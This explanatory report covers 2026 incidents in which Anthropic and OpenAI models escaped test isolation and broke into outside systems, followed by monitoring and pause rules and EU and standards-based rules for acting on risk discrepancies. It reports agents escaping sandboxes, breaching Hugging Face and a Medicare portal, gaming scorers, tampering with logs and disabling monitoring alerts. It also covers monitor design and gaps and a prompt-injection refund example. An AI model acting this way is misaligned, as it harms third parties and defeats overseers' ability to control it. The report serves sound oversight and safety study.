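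Developers measure a model's hacking ability by giving it a practice target to break into. They often switch off the classifiers and monitors that protect the public version to see what the model can do without them. Isolation then has to stop everything those safeguards would have stopped. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), testing without the safeguards is safe only if the tests are properly contained.

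Both companies took test isolation for granted. OpenAI had "tested and validated" its test environment, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and intended most agents to work separately. Anthropic told its models in prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, and believed this itself because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the environments.

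Both assumptions were wrong. From April, Anthropic's models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. On 18 June OpenAI's models got into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. By 8 July OpenAI's agents had got out of another test environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

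| Failure | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models in three organisations' systems | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | Anthropic notified those affected on 27 July and published on 30 July |
| OpenAI's agents on the internet during isolated training | From 26 May | An OpenAI team, late May, without grasping its importance | OpenAI, by 26 August |
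| OpenAI's models in the Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, August | OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September |
| OpenAI's agents in Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI, 19 to 20 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July |
| OpenAI's model on the internet during training | 20 September | OpenAI's monitors, within 15 minutes | OpenAI, by 25 September |

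### Who noticed first

Hugging Face noticed the July attack before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach, a blogger who summarised the company's own account. Three days later it published a disclosure and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

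OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about the company's credentials on 19 July, after the agents had turned to its internal networks. Investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out.

In late May an internal OpenAI team noticed instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. On 5 July the company opened a security incident after a service used by the tests had failed. The staff in charge did not know how significant the agents' messages were, so they repaired and rebuilt the service, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI traced the breach 55 days after the first recorded internet access on 26 May. For most of that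 time someone at the company had seen part of the problem, but the people who could have stopped the tests had not heard about it or did not understand it.

Nobody at Anthropic had noticed its three incidents before the company began a review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It stopped all cyber evaluations that day and had found all three incidents by the next day, 12 to 16 weeks after the earliest. The two victims it managed to reach had not detected the activity either. In one incident the model correctly reasoned that the target was real and stopped, but Anthropic learned of this only from the July review.

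The incidents were rare enough that spot checks could miss them. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and six of them, or about 1 in 23,500, belonged to the three incidents. Before July, it monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample a 47% chance. The review may have missed other runs like these, and Anthropic does not estimate how many.

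### Risk statements issued during the delay

A risk statement issued after a failure, but before the company notices it, rests on an assumption that has already proved false. The number of such unnoticed failures depends on how often failures occur and how long they take to find:

expected unnoticed failures = failures per day × average days until someone notices

Insurers use similar reasoning to set aside money for accidents that have happened but that nobody has reported yet. Suppose a company averages one isolation failure a month and takes 90 days on average to notice each one. At any moment, it can expect to have three failures it doesn't know about. If the failures are independent, the chance that it has no unnoticed failures is 5%. If it notices each failure within a day, the chance rises to 97%.

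The delays in the table probably understate the average, because they include only failures that somebody found. More have since emerged. In *What Also Happened*, a newsletter post from the autumn, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying it had notified dozens of third parties about misbehaviour by its models. He also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of security incidents between them, though these were not necessarily isolation failures.

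After a company notices a failure, it can correct its own risk estimate, but outsiders can't correct theirs until the company discloses the failure. On 20 July, the day its investigators traced the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It described how the company had paused internal access to a long-running model after failures that its pre-release tests had missed, and had restored limited access after adding tests and monitoring. Readers that day could not weigh this account against the breach.

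On 1 September OpenAI stated that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It already knew about the Medicare incident then, and told the Australian government about it nine days later. The statement may still have been correct, since it concerned a different model with its safeguards on. But outsiders could not take the incident into account when judging how well OpenAI contained its models.

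OpenAI has tried to shorten this second delay. In September it published a framework for reporting misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend) even before it has fully fixed the problem. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists the first six cases, some of which OpenAI had discovered on 25 May, more than three months earlier. The framework speeds up reporting but does not help find unknown failures. Risk statements would be easier to interpret if companies said what share of their test runs they had reviewed, and up to what date.

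### OpenAI's August pause and its rule for stopping

After tracing the breach, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code in research clusters or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided project by project whether work could resume. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

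OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it did not run them on the tests that led to the breach, so their coverage of those tests was zero, regardless of their catch rate. OpenAI now requires them for all training and tests with tools that involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it requires them whenever the model uses tools. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

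OpenAI also aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Similarly, an unresolved claim about severe harm blocks deployment under Srivastava's rules. In May and July, by contrast, work continued while staff were unsure what they had seen.

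The rule suits attacks that take days, like the one on Hugging Face, but faster ones could do damage before anyone responds. In one of Anthropic's incidents, code that a model had published ran on 15 outside systems within about an hour. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's November safety update.

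### Testing the new monitors

In October OpenAI replayed the recorded events of July through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that nobody has published an independent check of this result. Like the replayed jailbreaks in OpenAI's system cards, the test used an attack the company had already studied. In its August investigation OpenAI had used hindsight to improve a monitor's catch rate for the kinds of behaviour involved, so a good result on the same events was likely.

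The September failure is better evidence because it was new. A model in training reached the internet on 20 September, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But one detection isn't enough to estimate a catch rate. If the monitors caught one failure out of one, the exact 95% interval for the catch rate runs from 2.5% to 100%, and the count would omit any failure they missed.

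OpenAI can look for some of the misbehaviour that its system's first layer misses. That layer consists of detectors that need little compute and look for suspicious patterns inside the model, and a second model examines what they flag. Diario TI reports that OpenAI also sends the second model a random 5% of the traffic that the detectors did not flag, because it is still assessing whether they recognise unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Each miss that the second model finds in this sample therefore represents about 20 in all the unflagged traffic. The sample doesn't reveal misbehaviour that both layers fail to recognise.

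The monitors also depend on the agents not tampering with them. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI disclosed that agents doing internal coding tasks had weakened and turned off alerts in a monitoring system. OpenAI did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

After the failure of 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. It had said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. OpenAI was therefore relying on its own judgement, and had not stated a test result or failure rate that outsiders could check the decision against.

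On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. The training pause had not affected this model. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and more often continued with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

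Jain said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but did not specify the bar (NPR, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure*, 2026). NPR described the decision as a delay, and the Journal described it as scrapping the release. Both descriptions fit, because OpenAI hoped to train the same underlying model further and use it in later versions of GPT-6. Unlike the failures in the table, OpenAI found this one in its tests before customers had the model, so it could act without waiting for an incident.

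### Safety cases before training

On 29 September OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before they begin a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have long used them. OpenAI's version relies on training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it.

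The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main recommendations, which are that developers should attack their own test environments using partly trained versions of the new model and fix the gaps they find. They should set thresholds that block a run if the model recognises too often that it is being tested. They should also store transcripts where nobody can alter them and use a live monitor that can pause a run automatically.

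A safety case would require a developer to write down its assumption that agents can't escape, and what would happen if they did. Before July, OpenAI's evidence would have included a tested and validated sandbox. That might have satisfied a reviewer who asked only whether the sandbox worked, but asking what would detect an escape would have revealed that the monitors didn't cover those tests.

The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, but the agents breached Hugging Face during evaluations, which OpenAI's other rules cover. The proposal still addresses part of the cause, because some of the behaviour behind the breach first appeared in training. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

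By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its process and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. Its internal safety group "may" review these decisions, so that group's review is not guaranteed. The company no longer relies on sandboxing alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also commits it to training frontier models without live internet access, and describes teams of its strongest models that continuously try to break out of containment.

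### What Anthropic stopped and restarted

Anthropic published its changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August 2026. It admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Its programme for monitoring AI agents inside the company had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

| Activity on unreleased models | What Anthropic did | Condition for restarting | Status on 31 August |
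|---|---|---|---|
| Internal cyber tests | Paused briefly | Real-time classifier, review of recent transcripts, stronger isolation for high-risk tests | Running |
| Cyber tests by outside partners | Paused | Partners commit to a set of practices | Running |
| Higher-risk training environments | Paused for several weeks | A similar classifier; for some, manual review or a newer classifier | Most reinforcement learning running, some environments still paused |

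When a model tries to probe or escape its environment, or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic gives no miss rate or false alarm rate for it. The conditions for restarting required only that the measures exist. In ISO 14971 terms, meeting them is evidence that the measures were implemented, not that they are effective.

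In the transcript review, Anthropic found no case of a model in tests run inside its own sandbox tools breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources it was not supposed to access. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used. None led to a compromise of outside systems, and Anthropic was still fixing them.

Outside partners must now check before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, with no internet access by default. They should have the model try to escape under close supervision, and instruct it to stop and report if it succeeds. They also have to monitor tests continuously and confirm that each exercise can be solved, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for other routes. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet instead of claiming that it has no access. If the environment is misconfigured, the instruction still applies,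 whereas a false claim gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. On 30 July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of model alignment. A month later it attributed them to both. It now thought that the models might have interpreted evidence of the real internet in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and that they had been willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

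Anthropic suspected that training on tasks that reward cheating had contributed to the incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out and attack other systems, and none of the publicly available models that Anthropic tested behaved as badly. The experiment shows that such training can produce the behaviour, but not how much it contributed to the incidents. Anthropic was still investigating.

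More monitoring helps only if people act on the alerts. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correctly flagged training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use longer. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

### Anthropic's rating moves from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July, rated the risk from misalignment "very low". The card for Opus 5.5, published in September, rated it "low". The incidents disclosed on 30 July could have caused the change, but the dates alone don't prove that they did.

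Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August that covered February to July. The report raised the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the security blog rud.is. The later Opus 5.5 card matched that rating, so the change can't be attributed to something specific to that model.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic had also developed a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 and had new concerns about alignment. A more capable model can raise the risk even if it misbehaves no more often, because each failure can do more damage. Anthropic had described both alignment problems in system cards published before the incidents, so it may have learned more from the incidents about its containment than about its models.

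Another rating in the August report is more clearly connected to a failed control. According to rud.is, Anthropic revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons after finding a classifier gap it had missed for eleven months. It applied the revision retroactively, in effect admitting that the risk it first declared was too low. Anyone who relied on the original rating during those months was relying on a classifier that covered less than Anthropic thought.

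### What METR could check

OpenAI asked two outside organisations to examine the July incident: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. The investigators state that, except where they noted it, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Their report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's own is 37, according to Fortune (2026).

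*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports in a summary that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board. The agents spent days trying to make the test's scorer accept answers they had obtained by cheating, and some tried to tamper with logs. The attempted tampering supports OpenAI's later advice to keep transcripts where nobody can alter them, since investigators depend on those records.

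OpenAI set the investigation period as 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists it as 26 June to 13 July. Both periods exclude the warning signs in May, the Medicare incident on 18 June and the days just before OpenAI's alert on 19 July. The investigation therefore provides independent evidence about the agents' behaviour but little about why OpenAI took so long to notice. Apart from Hugging Face's records, most of the dates in the table come from the companies whose controls failed.

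According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would require running all the models involved, seeing complete transcripts or environments, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents. Investigators could also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. The interviews matter most for explaining the detection delay, because transcripts can't show why a team that saw forbidden internet access in May didn't get the tests stopped.

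Anthropic and METR have discussed a review of Anthropic's incidents that would include all the transcripts and the ability to run the relevant models. Anthropic was still planning the review at the end of August. The review would let METR check the count of six runs, provided its access extends to the 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic found no incident.

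## Rules for acting on a discrepancy: EU law and published proposals

Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves when to stop work, what to fix and when to resume. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, will leave companies less freedom over systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Engineers and researchers have also proposed rules for responding when evidence contradicts a declared risk.

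### Four articles of the AI Act

Four articles require the provider, the company that puts a high-risk system on the market, to judge the remaining risk, monitor the system, report serious harm and correct what is wrong, in a repeating cycle. The steps below follow the current text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, *Article 72* and *Article 20*, using the example of a company that sells a tool for screening job applications.

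1. Before release, Article 9 requires the company to reduce foreseeable risks until what remains, for each hazard and overall, "is judged to be acceptable". It must test the tool against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it defined in advance. It decides that the tool may wrongly reject at most 5% of qualified applicants, and its tests show 4%.
2. After release, Article 72 requires it to collect and analyse performance data actively throughout the tool's lifetime. Employers interview a random sample of rejected applicants, and the company estimates from the results that the tool wrongly rejects 9%.
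3. Article 9 then requires it to evaluate any risk that the monitoring data reveal. Managers have to decide whether 9% is acceptable.
4. If it isn't, the tool no longer complies with the Act. Article 20 requires the company to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately, and to inform the employers that use it.

Step 3 is the weak point because the Act does not define an acceptable level of risk and leaves the first judgement to the provider. Article 9 requires thresholds for the tests, but neither it nor Article 72 requires the provider to act when the monitored rate crosses those thresholds. The company could take no action, arguing that human recruiters do worse than 9%. An authority could disagree, but would first have to learn the figure.

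The monitoring plan could close this gap. It is part of the technical documentation, so if a company committed in its plan to act above 5%, authorities could hold it to that commitment. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans, which could settle whether they need such thresholds.

The company may also struggle to find the cause. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with an Italian bank on recruitment tools that use another company's language model. The tool's provider must comply with the Act, but it often lacks the technical information about the model that it would need as evidence of compliance. If a model update doubled the error rate, the provider might have to work that out from its own tests.

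### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A provider must report such an incident as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused it, and at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, according to activemind.legal's *Article 73*. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73*.

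The Commission published draft guidance on these reports in September 2025. In its view, an indirect link between the AI system and the harm is enough to require a report. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance* gives the example of an incorrect medical analysis. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* adds that the organisation using the system takes over the provider's duties if it can't reach the provider, for instance if the provider hasn't answered within 24 hours. Authorities have seven days after receiving a report to take appropriate measures.

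Reporting depends on harm, so a large discrepancy may not be reportable. The screening tool's extra rejections would be reportable only if they broke a law protecting fundamental rights, for example by discriminating against women. A death is reportable even if the provider had declared that such deaths would occasionally happen.

### Postponed dates and missing standards

Authorities can't enforce the whole loop yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Articles 9 and 20 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those for medical devices and toys (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*).

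Articles 72 and 73 aren't named in the postponement and formally took effect on 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are postponed, and Article 72 is about monitoring compliance with requirements that don't apply yet. The two articles therefore seem to have little practical effect before December 2027.

According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market at the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). A provider that discovers a discrepancy in an older system may therefore prefer a small fix, because a thorough redesign could bring the system under the Act.

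One reason for the delay was the late arrival of harmonised standards, technical documents that translate the Act's general requirements into specific practices. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The first standard, on quality management, became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Its presumption of compliance covers Article 17, on quality management systems, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

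The standard that would matter most for residual risk, *AI Risk Management* (2026), is still a draft. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC submitted it to their members for comment in May, and the German standards body, DIN (2026), consulted on it until 11 November. Providers also lack harmonised standards for other technical requirements, such as logging, human oversight and accuracy.

To speed up work on urgent AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that these standards could skip the final vote if the consultation went well, leaving comments for the next version. The Commission must still review each standard before companies can rely on it. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that the Ombudswoman had asked the Commission for more openness about this work. Openness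 matters because the risk management standard could shape what counts as acceptable in step 3.

Other parts of the Act already apply. Companies that use prohibited practices, such as social scoring, face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. It doesn't appear to have used this power yet.

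### Model reports under the Code of Practice

The Act adds duties for general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm, whose providers must assess and reduce that risk. Providers can voluntarily follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it that summer, while Meta refused.

When a signatory releases a model, it gives the Commission's AI Office a model report. The report describes the model and its expected uses, the evaluations and their results, and the safeguards and their limitations. It must also explain why the remaining risk is acceptable, what the safety margin is, and under which foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. Stating these conditions makes it possible to refute a declaration made in words, such as "very low risk".

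The provider has to revise the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code's examples include:

- one of the conditions named in the report has occurred;
- the model's abilities have changed materially, for example through further training or new tools;
- people use the model in materially different ways;
- the model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or near miss;
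- new evidence suggests that the evaluations were inaccurate or no longer represent real use.

Anthropic's discovery that one of its weapons classifiers had a gap for eleven months would probably qualify. If the provider deliberately changes the model, it must finish the revision before releasing the change. Otherwise, it has a reasonable amount of time to finish. For its most capable models, it must generally also send the AI Office an update every six months.

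The Code has a separate procedure for serious incidents. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists deadlines of two days for critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and 15 for other cases. Reports should include relevant patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. As with the high-risk rules, the deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so they would not have shortened the 55 days from the first recorded internet access by OpenAI's agents until the company traced the Hugging Face breach.

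The Code also specifies who inside the company should look for such problems. According to *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by DG CNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, a provider must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. This could address one failure at OpenAI, where staff noticed forbidden internet access in May but did not get the tests stopped.

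### Indicators that can refute a safety claim

The Code lets a provider describe in words what would undermine its explanation, whereas UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, requires measurements. The developer writes a safety case for the vehicle and breaks it down into claims. A safety performance indicator is a metric with a threshold, tied to one of those claims. If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false, even if nobody was hurt.

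Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars illegally pass a stopped school bus in no more than 1 in 10,000 encounters, but they then do so three times in 5,000. If the claim were true, the chance of three or more passes would be at most about 1.4%, so the company should treat the claim as false. It must then revise its safety case. It can improve the cars, correct the argument, or adopt a weaker claim and show that the cars are still safe enough.

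An ordinary performance metric does not have this effect. If the average distance between software faults falls by a tenth, engineers may worry, but the drop doesn't make a claim in the safety case false unless that claim depended on the distance.

Indicators on narrower claims can also show where a fault lies. The company might separately claim that its remote assistants recognise active school bus signals at least 999 times in 1,000. When a remote assistant gave a Waymo the wrong answer in January 2026, an indicator on that claim would have recorded the error, but an indicator on whether the software waits for buses would not.

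UL 4600 lets the developer set the numbers and requires an independent assessment of the safety case. It does not require a company to report a breach to a regulator. OpenAI's proposed safety cases also include thresholds, which can block a training run.

### R-BED: evidence that expires

UL 4600 links a metric to a claim. Srivastava's R-BED also links the claim to a decision about whether the system may operate. Under R-BED, an organisation records the residual risk as an upper confidence bound or as an explicit abstention, a statement that there is too little evidence for an estimate. It may not leave the field blank or enter zero. A named person then chooses one of five outcomes.

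| Outcome | What it permits |
|---|---|
| Deploy | Operation within stated limits until the authorization expires |
| Restrict | Operation with limits on scope, exposure, duration and users while evidence is incomplete |
| Escalate | Nothing new until a higher authority decides |
| Remediate | No extension until the team fixes the fault and someone independent retests the system |
| Stop | No operation, either temporarily or permanently |

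Deploy and Restrict have to satisfy eight rules:

1. A named person has signed a dated authorization that expires.
2. The authorization states which events cancel it and how monitoring would detect them.
3. Deploy is forbidden if evidence refutes an important claim, or if an absolute prohibition is refuted or unresolved. The team sets thresholds for rates before the test.
4. Deploy is also forbidden while a claim about a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved.
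5. Restrict needs specific limits. If the doubt concerns a severe or irreversible harm, it also needs a control outside the model that has been shown to block the route to that harm.
6. A control counts only if there is evidence that it works.
7. For severe or irreversible harms, some of the evidence must come from outside the team that built the system, and the approver can't be the evaluator or the business owner.
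8. Residual risk is a bound or an abstention, insurance doesn't count as reducing harm, and exceptions expire.

Each piece of evidence applies to one configuration and has a review date and, if needed, an expiry date. The team also records how strongly the evidence depends on each component, which helps determine what happens when a component changes. If the evidence depends critically on the model, a patch to the model triggers a review, a minor update requires a retest, and a major update invalidates the evidence. A claim that relies on invalid evidence becomes unresolved, and the person in charge must review the authorization.

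Under these rules, AISI's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards would have needed repeating after OpenAI changed them, and replaying known jailbreaks would not have been a substitute. Srivastava does not model the effect of many small patches, so a system could change a great deal without any single update triggering a retest.

### The refund agent

Srivastava illustrates the method with an invented customer-support agent that can issue refunds up to a limit, with approval. An attacker hides instructions in a note that the agent retrieves. Three of the claims are that such a note can't override the refund policy, that a check on the company's server rejects refunds over the limit, and that the agent never completes an unauthorised refund. The team set the tolerable failure rate for the server check at 10% for a small pilot.

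| Claim | First test | Status | After the fix | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes can't override the refund policy | 3 of 20 notes caused an over-limit call | Refuted | Calls still occur, but the server stops them | Contained |
| The server rejects over-limit refunds | 0 of 25 forced attempts completed | Unresolved (upper bound 13.7%) | 0 of 60 completed | Supported (upper bound 6.0%) |
| No unauthorised refund ever completes | No realistic outcome data | Unresolved | No realistic outcome data | Unresolved |

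After the first test, the organisation restricts the agent to a sandbox. The team adds an independent authorisation service on the server, and a reviewer from outside the team repeats the attack. The model is no better at resisting the notes, and the improvement comes entirely from a control that the model can't influence.

Rule 3 still blocks general deployment because the third claim is an absolute prohibition without enough evidence, but the organisation can approve a 30-day pilot on 5% of tickets. The 5% cap limits only the scale of any damage, so rule 5 also requires the server controls that block the route to it. For an over-limit refund, the record gives a residual risk of at most 6.0% per forced attempt. For harm from the refund policy itself, such as unfairly denied refunds, it records an abstention because nobody has outcome data.

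The harm from a 6.0% miss rate depends on how many malicious notes the system receives. Suppose the pilot handles 1,000 tickets, 10 of them with malicious notes. If 15% of those notes cause an over-limit call, as in the first test, and 6% of those calls succeed, the company should expect about 0.1 bad refunds. With 1,000 malicious notes, it should expect nine.

The status can also depend on a statistical convention. Elsewhere, R-BED counts 29 trials without a failure as enough for a 10% threshold, which is correct for a one-sided bound. The refund example uses two-sided intervals, which require 36 such trials. A team with 30 clean trials could report a one-sided bound of 9.5% and pass, or a two-sided bound of 11.6% and fail, so it should choose the convention along with the threshold. The example also doesn't specify how much clean pilot data would settle the third claim, which no finite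 number of trials can prove.

Srivastava says the method has not been empirically validated and lists seven hypotheses for others to test. One is that the rules block decisions experts consider unsupported without blocking many that experts would support. The refund example shows that the rules produce a definite answer, but not that it is better than the one a competent manager would reach without them.

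### Turning a failed metric into a risk record

R-BED relies on people to fill in and read its records. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that generates part of the record while a model trains. The paper extends OSCAL, a format from the US standards institute NIST that lets computers read security controls and test results. The US government's cloud security programme already uses OSCAL.

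A compliance officer writes each control into a file as a metric, a threshold and the risk it addresses. The file has sixteen new fields, including the justification for the threshold and the criterion for accepting the remaining risk. During training, the software calculates the metric and compares it with the threshold. If the metric fails, the software creates a risk record with the actual value and the affected groups, and adds an open item to a list of repairs. Depending on the setting, it also logs the failure, warns the team or halts the training run.

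Cilla Ugarte and colleagues tested this on a credit scoring model and a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants. Four of the five controls passed. The fifth compares outcomes between age groups as a ratio, where 1 means equal outcomes. The ratio was 0.286, below the 0.50 threshold, so the software opened a risk record and a repair item. The team had adjusted the data only for gender and left the age gap for a later round. The halt setting would have stopped the run.

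The result of the gender control depends on which rates are compared. The software recorded a ratio of 0.818, just above the 0.80 threshold. The paper also gives rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, whose ratio of 0.787 would fail. These appear to be the shares of women and men whom the dataset labels bad credit risks. The ratio of the good-risk shares, 64.84% and 72.32%, is 0.90, which would pass easily. A machine-readable record can show which number the software compared with the threshold, but someone still has to check that it was the right one.

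The second test used a pre-trained model that outlines 105 anatomical structures in CT scans. The software produced 37 results for different patient groups without any change to the model's code, but the paper does not report the scores. The two tests show that the pipeline runs on different kinds of model, but they don't cover language models or agents.

The software's checks also end at release. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues describe how a monitoring tool could read the same file and check live data, but they have not built one, so the pipeline can't yet detect a gap between declared and observed risk once a system is in use. One of them founded the company that maintains the software, though the code is public.

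### Four differences between the rules

| Rule | Who sets the threshold | Who observes | What happens automatically | Who approves a new declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider, before testing | Provider, with data from users of the system | Nothing at a set figure; deadlines for reporting serious incidents | Provider; an outside body for some systems |
| Code of Practice | Provider | Provider, with some outside evaluators | Nothing; the provider must revise its report | Provider, which sends the revision to the AI Office |
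| UL 4600 | Developer | Developer | The claim counts as false | Developer, after independent assessment |
| R-BED | Organisation, before testing | Organisation, with independent retests for severe harms | Evidence expires and claims become unresolved | A named person, separate from the evaluator for severe harms |
| OSCAL pipeline | Compliance officer | Software, during training | A risk record, and a halt if the setting requires it | No approval step; the team fixes the model or edits the file |

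In all five, the organisation responsible for the system chooses its own threshold. The Basel rule, by contrast, sets one standard and one scale of penalties for every bank. Such a rule needs a quantity that every firm can measure in the same way, and AI developers don't yet have one for most harms.

The rules also differ in how much they leave to judgement after a failure. The pipeline can halt a training run without human approval, which is reasonable because halting a run usually only causes a delay. Switching off a live system can itself cause harm, for instance if doctors rely on it, so R-BED's register only flags that someone must decide what to do.

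### Lenient thresholds and less looking

A company that must act when a figure crosses a threshold can avoid acting by setting a lenient threshold or by searching less hard for failures. Automatic consequences strengthen the incentive to do both. A company that expects a 10% miss rate has good reason to declare 20% if exceeding the declared rate would force it to withdraw the product.

Requiring a justification makes a lenient threshold easier to challenge. The pipeline's file has a field for one, and the justification given for the gender threshold of 0.80 is a US rule of thumb for employment discrimination. The age threshold in the same test was only 0.50. A reviewer can ask why, but the software accepts any text in the field. Banks face a stronger deterrent, because a bank that overstates its risk must hold more capital. An AI developer would face a similar deterrent only if it had to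 publish its threshold and customers could compare it with competitors' thresholds.

Article 9 and R-BED both require the threshold to be fixed before the test, but this helps less if the company already knows roughly how its system performs and can choose a threshold it expects to meet easily.

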